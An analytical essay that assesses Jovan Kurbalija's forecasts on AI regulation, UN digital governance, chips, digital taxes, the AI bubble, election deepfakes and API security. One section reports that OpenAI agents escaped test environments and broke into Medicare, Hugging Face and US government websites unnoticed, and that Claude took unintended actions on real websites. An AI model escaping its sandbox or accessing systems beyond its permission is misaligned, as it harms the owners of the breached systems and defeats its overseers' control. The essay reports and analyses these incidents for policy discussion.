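Kurbalija divides AI into four layers and asks which of them the law should regulate. DiploFoundation was already teaching this scheme in April 2024. He later added "knowledge" to the data layer, because a model trained on someone's writing absorbs that person's ideas as well as the words.

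| Layer | What belongs to it | Existing rules he points to |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, data centres, electricity | Technical standards, environmental law, export controls |
| Data and knowledge | Text, images and ideas used for training | Data protection, copyright |
| Algorithms | The models and their capabilities | None that he thinks worth extending |
| Uses | Hiring, medicine, weapons, deepfakes | Contract, liability, labour and criminal law |

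Kurbalija argues that law governs people and not tools. Nineteenth-century courts needed no special law of the horse because they could apply property and liability rules to people who used horses. Likewise, whoever develops an AI system or profits from it should answer for the harm it does. He also cites the internet, which grew quickly while governments regulated what people did online and mostly left its technical standards alone. When someone in the 2025 audience asked about an AI treaty, he described having his students draft one on a single page. His point was that they usually want rules about something more specific, such as hate speech. However, Digital Watch's *Ancient history can bring clarity to AI regulation and digital diplomacy* notes that he would accept new AI rules where there is a clear legal gap.

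His main objection to regulating models is that governments can't measure the right thing. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Kurbalija said that DeepSeek had shown such limits to be futile. A rough calculation supports him. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

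6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

One of the best models of early 2025 was therefore at about a third of the EU's computing-power threshold. But the Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users. The companies with the strongest models still use far more computing power than that model did, so the threshold covers the models that lawmakers worry about most.

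In January 2025 Kurbalija forecast that attention would move to the data and uses layers. It did, but the forecast only partly held because lawmakers turned to the models as well. On data, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. On uses, California passed a law on companion chatbots that autumn. On models, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California enacted SB 53 the next month. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires their largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company.

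That last duty seemed rather theoretical until 2026. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, first published on Diplo's blog, Görgen (2026) listed what OpenAI's agents had done that summer. They had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, Medicare, in June and into Hugging Face, the main platform for open AI models, in July. They had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An outside laboratory, Transluce, discovered the intrusions into the US government sites, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites.

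Some of these agents had escaped from test environments, so the harm came before any customer had used a product. Kurbalija could answer that testing is a use, and that his principle makes developers responsible. Existing law does apply to developers to some extent. A legal advocacy group, for example, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's anti-hacking law. But a lawsuit comes after the damage and doesn't require anyone to monitor an agent during a test. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was monitoring its new models too little during testing. Managers replied that the tests had to keep to the release schedule.

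The laws aimed at models did not prevent the break-ins either. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a company may not have to report a break-in that hurts no one. The AI Act exempts some research and testing before release. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) says some lawyers think the exemption covers these cases. These gaps are reasons to write better rules for models, and they don't support Kurbalija's argument for leaving the model layer alone. That argument is hard to defend when a model can do damage on its developer's own computers.

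### The UN processes

Three UN processes recur in Kurbalija's forecasts. The first is the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The second is the annual Internet Governance Forum, which came out of WSIS. The third is the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which governments added newer subjects, including AI.

In January 2023, Kurbalija expected the UN to adopt the Global Digital Compact at its Summit of the Future in 2024. The UN did so on 22 September, after what Digital Watch described as 18 months of negotiations, but the summit was already on its calendar when he made the prediction. A forecast from January 2024 deserves more credit. According to the machine-written report on Digital Watch, he expected that year's work to lay the foundation for decisive choices about AI later. The Compact committed governments to creating a scientific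 panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

The main event of 2025 was the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), with a final resolution due that December, as CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2025* set out. Kurbalija saw a chance to merge the follow-up to WSIS with that of the Global Digital Compact. He also said the Internet Governance Forum's ability to produce recommendations would be "make or break" for many small countries. His hope for a merger partly came true, as the resolution included a request for a joint plan for carrying out the two agreements, but they remain separate. The resolution also made the Forum permanent, but the Forum still cannot make decisions.

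### More meetings and little progress in 2026

In a January 2026 session transcribed by Digital Watch, Kurbalija predicted that there would be many events and discussions, "but ultimately we won't be advancing". He proposed judging progress by whether governments can protect people's digital interests. He gave the example of a Serbian whose business depended on a YouTube channel. YouTube removed the channel and ignored the owner's complaints, and Kurbalija said that only the American or Chinese government could have helped.

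Events at the UN have mostly matched his forecast. Digital Watch's *Looking ahead* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the United States out of 31 UN bodies, including two that support WSIS and the Forum, with unclear consequences. The new scientific panel has started work and published a brief on the risks of AI agents, but it can only advise.

The American companies' pledge fits even better. On 29 September, some 20 executives and investors met Trump at the White House, where the heads of the largest AI companies signed a commitment described as "morally binding". According to Görgen's account, it recommends only internal controls during training and an external auditor, whose reports go to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg explained that this committee is each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone.

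The EU is the exception, because since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents, perhaps that month. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market is an advance, even though it hasn't yet used it.

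Kurbalija also overlooks the EU in his example. Since 2024, YouTubers in the EU who lose a channel have been able to take the case to an independent dispute body under the Digital Services Act, although the body's decisions don't bind the platform. Serbia is outside the EU, so this wouldn't have helped the man Kurbalija knew. The "no advance" forecast was right about the UN and the US government but wrong about the EU.

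Kurbalija also expected conflict between the EU and American platforms to be the main issue for online content in 2026. He sided with the EU, arguing that technology companies had no place telling Germany, with its history, that it may not ban Nazi material. The forecast held, but the conflict was already under way. The Commission had fined Musk's platform X €120 million in December 2025, and the United States had responded with visa bans on a former EU commissioner and four other people. In late January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, which users had prompted to undress people in photographs. Parliament's June changes to the AI Act included a ban on apps that do this.

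## Predictions about geopolitics, markets, security and elections

Kurbalija's geopolitical forecasts were most accurate on chips and digital taxes, where governments had already taken sides. His forecasts about markets and voters fit a wider range of outcomes, so they are harder to judge.

### Chips

In January 2023, Kurbalija wrote on Digital Watch that China would need years to learn to make a new generation of advanced processors. Trump had begun cutting off China's access to leading chips and the machines that make them, and Biden had continued the policy. The United States was also planning to invest $280 billion in domestic research and production.

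Within eight months the forecast looked wrong. Huawei began selling a new phone without saying how powerful its chip was. TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, found a seven-nanometre processor in it made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei’s new phone shows China’s chip breakthrough*. The nanometre figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same space. James, in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, explained that SMIC had used multiple patterning, which prints one layer of a chip in several passes because the machine can't draw such fine lines in one. In January 2024, according to the machine-written report on Digital Watch, Kurbalija said China had surprised everyone and people had underestimated its progress.

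The chip was a smaller advance than it seemed. TechInsights had already found a simpler SMIC chip of the same class in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had been making seven-nanometre chips since 2018, which put China about five years behind the leaders. Apple released a phone with a three-nanometre processor a few weeks after Huawei's phone came out.

The gap is still wide. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei's strongest AI chip has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei also makes far fewer chips, partly because China produces too little of the fast memory they need. Epoch AI combines performance and volume by converting each company's 2026 output into H100-equivalents:

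Huawei: 1.5 million chips ≈ 0.88 million H100-equivalents

Nvidia: 5.9 million chips ≈ 23 million H100-equivalents

Huawei's share of Nvidia's output: 0.88 ÷ 23 ≈ 3.8%

These figures describe chips on paper, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found a similar gap between individual sites. They studied Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. Their estimate for the site is 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the upper end is only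 about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Most of the chips at the site are Huawei's 910C, and a teardown cited by Epoch AI found foreign parts in that model, including processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

Kurbalija's 2023 forecast proved correct, and if anything he abandoned it too easily in 2024, when one phone made China's progress look faster than it was.

China can also get computing power from foreign clouds. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts its remote use of them at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year, more than Huawei's annual output, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Washington and the American laboratories moved in November to close off this route, along with chip smuggling and the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Yew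 and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's advantage is electricity. For now, though, it is short of chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has shelved overseas sales because Chinese customers want more than it can supply.

### Digital hubs and TikTok

In January 2026, Kurbalija predicted that the digital world would keep splitting around "two or three hubs": the United States, China and perhaps the EU. He distinguished this from a technical split. Emails still cross every border, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would use ICANN's position under Californian law to remove a country from the internet's address system.

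The prediction held for the American and Chinese hubs, which moved further apart. Besides the American measures that Parekh describes, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). DeepSeek now runs a substantial part of the live traffic for one of its models on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). However, the Chinese draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app, and many American companies have been adopting Chinese open-weight models. The European part of the prediction can't be scored, because "two or three" hubs is right whether or not Europe becomes one.

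EU governments adopted a declaration on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, and the European Commission wanted to achieve that sovereignty through open-source software. Kurbalija found it awkward for Europe's chances that the latest model from Mistral, the leading French AI company, used methods that China's DeepSeek had published.

Two of Kurbalija's forecasts mention TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2023 he called its status in the United States the main test of relations with China. This prediction was partly right, because the test came a year late, in April 2024, when Congress required ByteDance to sell the American business or face a ban.

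In January 2025, Kurbalija warned that other countries could follow the American example on TikTok and demand the "domestication" of Instagram and YouTube. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law that month, but Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days on his first day in office (German Marshall Fund, *TransatlanTech Insider*, 2025). He later extended the delay several times. A new joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each hold 15% of it, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%.

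The condition for his warning was therefore met only after the forecast year had ended, and no comparable forced sale of Instagram or YouTube is known to have followed. But Kurbalija defined domestication broadly, as bringing a service under local jurisdiction "legally, financially, practically". Under that definition, Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s or a French tax on Facebook might count, and governments were taking such measures before any of them acted against TikTok. A forced sale would have been a clear test, but his broader wording makes the warning impossible to score.

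### Digital taxes

In January 2023, Kurbalija wrote on CircleID that 2023 would be "a decisive year" for online taxation, whatever the outcome of talks led by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The talks addressed the problem that a technology company can earn a great deal in a country where it has no office and pays little tax. Under the proposal, Pillar One would give the countries where customers live a share of the largest companies' profits, and Pillar Two would set a minimum corporate tax of 15%. Kurbalija expected Pillar One to be the hard part, and noted that Canada and France were threatening to act alone.

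Pillar One applies to companies with revenue above €20 billion and works roughly like this:

Profit to share out = 25% × (profit − 10% of revenue)

A company with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit would have a quarter of its profit above €10 billion, or €5 billion, taxed where its customers are. The split between countries depends mainly on where the company earns its revenue, although for online advertising that means where the users are. In 2025 Kurbalija instead told his audience that the split depended basically on how many internet users each country had.

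Kurbalija's forecast of a "decisive year" for digital taxation was wrong. In July 2023, 138 countries agreed to hold off on new digital taxes while they finished the Pillar One treaty. They published a text in October but missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it, and Canada passed its own tax that month. He had correctly predicted that Pillar One would cause trouble and that Canada would lose patience.

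His 2025 forecast was much better. In the session transcribed by Digital Watch, he called digital taxes "completely underestimated" in discussions of Trump's presidency and said they could shake US relations with its partners. TechRadar's *Trump threatens tariffs against any foreign nations taxing US tech giants* describes a memorandum Trump signed in February threatening tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies. These taxes were among the new administration's first targets, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is enlisting Trump in its war against higher taxes*. India dropped its 6% tax on online advertising from April. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax, and Canada withdrew it two days later, hours before the first payments were due. Britain kept its 2% tax in its trade deal with Washington.

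In January 2026 the countries in the OECD talks also weakened the minimum tax, which had seemed safe in 2023, by agreeing to exempt American multinationals from most of it. The prediction was correct, and it was useful because most commentary in the January when Kurbalija made it was about TikTok and Elon Musk.

A prediction about cryptocurrencies from the same talk was wrong. Three executive orders were under discussion, and Kurbalija thought Trump would sign only the one creating a crypto council, because the others, including one for a national reserve, would mean intervening in the financial system. Trump created a bitcoin reserve on 6 March, as Kurbalija reported on CircleID. The order avoided most of the difficulty he had foreseen by using about 200,000 bitcoins that the government had already confiscated.

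### The AI bubble

In January 2025, Kurbalija warned that AI investment could be a bubble. He argued that companies' valuations and spending far exceeded what their AI business could justify, and that the sums were large enough to threaten whole economies. He cited a hint of this risk from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, and thought DeepSeek's cheap model made the danger more realistic. Nvidia's shares fell that month but later recovered, and no general collapse followed in 2025. Because he warned only of a risk, the prediction can't be scored as right or wrong.

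A year later, in the session transcribed by Digital Watch, he was more definite. He said the bubble existed in public debate, share prices and the building of data centres. To show its size, he noted that Nvidia was worth more than the combined yearly output of all African economies. This is true, but it compares a company's price with a year's income. He argued that the bubble was "too big to burst", because pension funds had put so much into companies like Nvidia that a crash could bring down the global economy. He expected "many small bursts" among start-ups instead, with a few large companies absorbing what was left.

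The weak step in Kurbalija's argument is inferring that a crash won't happen because it would be terrible. Investors sell to protect themselves, even if a crash would hurt everyone else. A government can step in, but usually to keep banks and markets working, which doesn't protect shareholders. In 2008 the American authorities rescued banks they considered too big to fail after the banks' shares had already collapsed. Part of his case that there is a bubble has also weakened, because language models never plateaued.

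AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026). The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). By 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (December 2026).

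These falls are small compared with the dot-com crash, which Kurbalija used as his reference point. The Nasdaq lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. So his prediction that the bubble wouldn't burst like that has held so far, though the year isn't quite over. His forecast of small bursts has little support yet, because the falls hit the large listed companies that he expected to come out stronger. There has been some consolidation, since SpaceX took over the AI company xAI and bought Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. But Cursor was a successful business when its owners sold it, not a failed start-up bought cheaply.

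Debt could still make "too big to burst" a poor guide if AI revenue doesn't grow fast enough to service it, and nobody knows yet whether it will. In late November the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips, so one firm's trouble quickly spreads to the other. Shareholders lose money when shares fall, but defaults spread losses to banks, insurers and pension funds, including some that never meant to invest in AI.

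### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

Kurbalija expected AI-generated deepfakes to harm the many elections of 2024. According to the machine-written report, he also thought people would produce deepfakes faster than detection tools could catch them.

Ten days after his talk, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls from a copy of Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden still won, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. This was the sort of incident Kurbalija had in mind, but later studies found few such incidents with a visible effect.

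Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, studied Wired magazine's database of political uses of AI around the world. In half of the cases nobody was trying to deceive anyone, for example when a candidate used AI to speak to voters in another language. Most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI. In December 2024, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated. Stockwell and colleagues (2024) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation measurably changed the American presidential election result.

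These studies can't rule out harm, because they count only the fakes that somebody noticed, which leaves out those shared in private messages. They also provide little evidence about the slower harm that occurs when people stop believing genuine recordings. The prediction was partly right, since harmful deepfakes did appear, but the measurable harm was much smaller than Kurbalija and many others expected.

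### Geo-emotions and the American midterms

Kurbalija predicted that in 2026 "geo-emotions", his term for differences in how populations feel about AI, would matter more than geopolitics or economics. He cited an Ipsos survey in which 38% of Americans were enthusiastic about AI, compared with about 80% of Chinese. He described the US public as sceptical and the industry as enthusiastic, with close ties to the president. He thought this divide would be "probably not decisive, but important" in the November elections.

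The figure measures something narrower than he implied. The Ipsos AI Monitor, the yearly survey he seems to have meant, asks people whether "products and services using artificial intelligence" make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. Neither question covers the AI industry, regulation or data centres. Across the 30 countries surveyed in 2025, about half of respondents agreed with each statement, and many may have agreed with both. Ipsos also warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and well-off than the population, which may exaggerate the contrast with the United States.

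The feeling showed in November, when voters sided against data centres in nearly every one of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire relayed in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) found only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

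These complaints would apply to any large factory that uses a lot of water, and a person can use a chatbot every day and still not want to pay more for electricity because of one. More than half of American employees already use AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). But AI is the main reason for the building boom, and people who distrust an industry are less willing to put up with the problems it causes. Separating the two motives would take a survey of the same voters, or a comparison between towns where bills had risen and towns where they hadn't. Going by what opponents said, bills and other local problems probably drove more of the opposition than fear of the technology did.

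The national result is even harder to attribute to AI. Democrats won the midterms, but the president's party nearly always loses seats in them. Trump's shift in language does suggest that worry about AI had become a political problem. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", but by early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026).

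Kurbalija correctly predicted, ten months ahead, that AI's unpopular side would become an election issue. But he attributed this to feelings about AI and years of doomsday talk, and hardly considered the price of electricity.

### Software connections as a weak point

An API (application programming interface) is a set of rules that lets one program use another. When a company adds a chatbot to its website, for example, its software usually sends each question through an API to a provider such as OpenAI, with a secret key that identifies the company, and receives the answer the same way. An intruder who gains control of a key or a connected tool can therefore get whatever access the company had granted that key or tool. The company also depends on the provider to keep the connection open.

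In January 2026, Kurbalija said that millions of such connections to AI systems were potential back doors and that the problem was "completely under the radar". Diplo, a small organisation, had close to 500 of them. Kurbalija was right about the weakness, but others had already noticed it. Security companies had widely discussed an August 2025 case in which intruders used stolen credentials from Drift, an AI chatbot for sales teams, to reach the customer records of more than 700 organisations.

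The largest theft of 2026 supports part of his warning. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element; the other steps needed no AI.

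Kurbalija's forecast was partly right about where to look for danger. An AI tool with access to a company's systems became a way to attack it, as he had warned. But he was worried about connections to outside providers, and this tool was the victim's own. The thieves also relied heavily on deceiving people, which no change to an API would have prevented.
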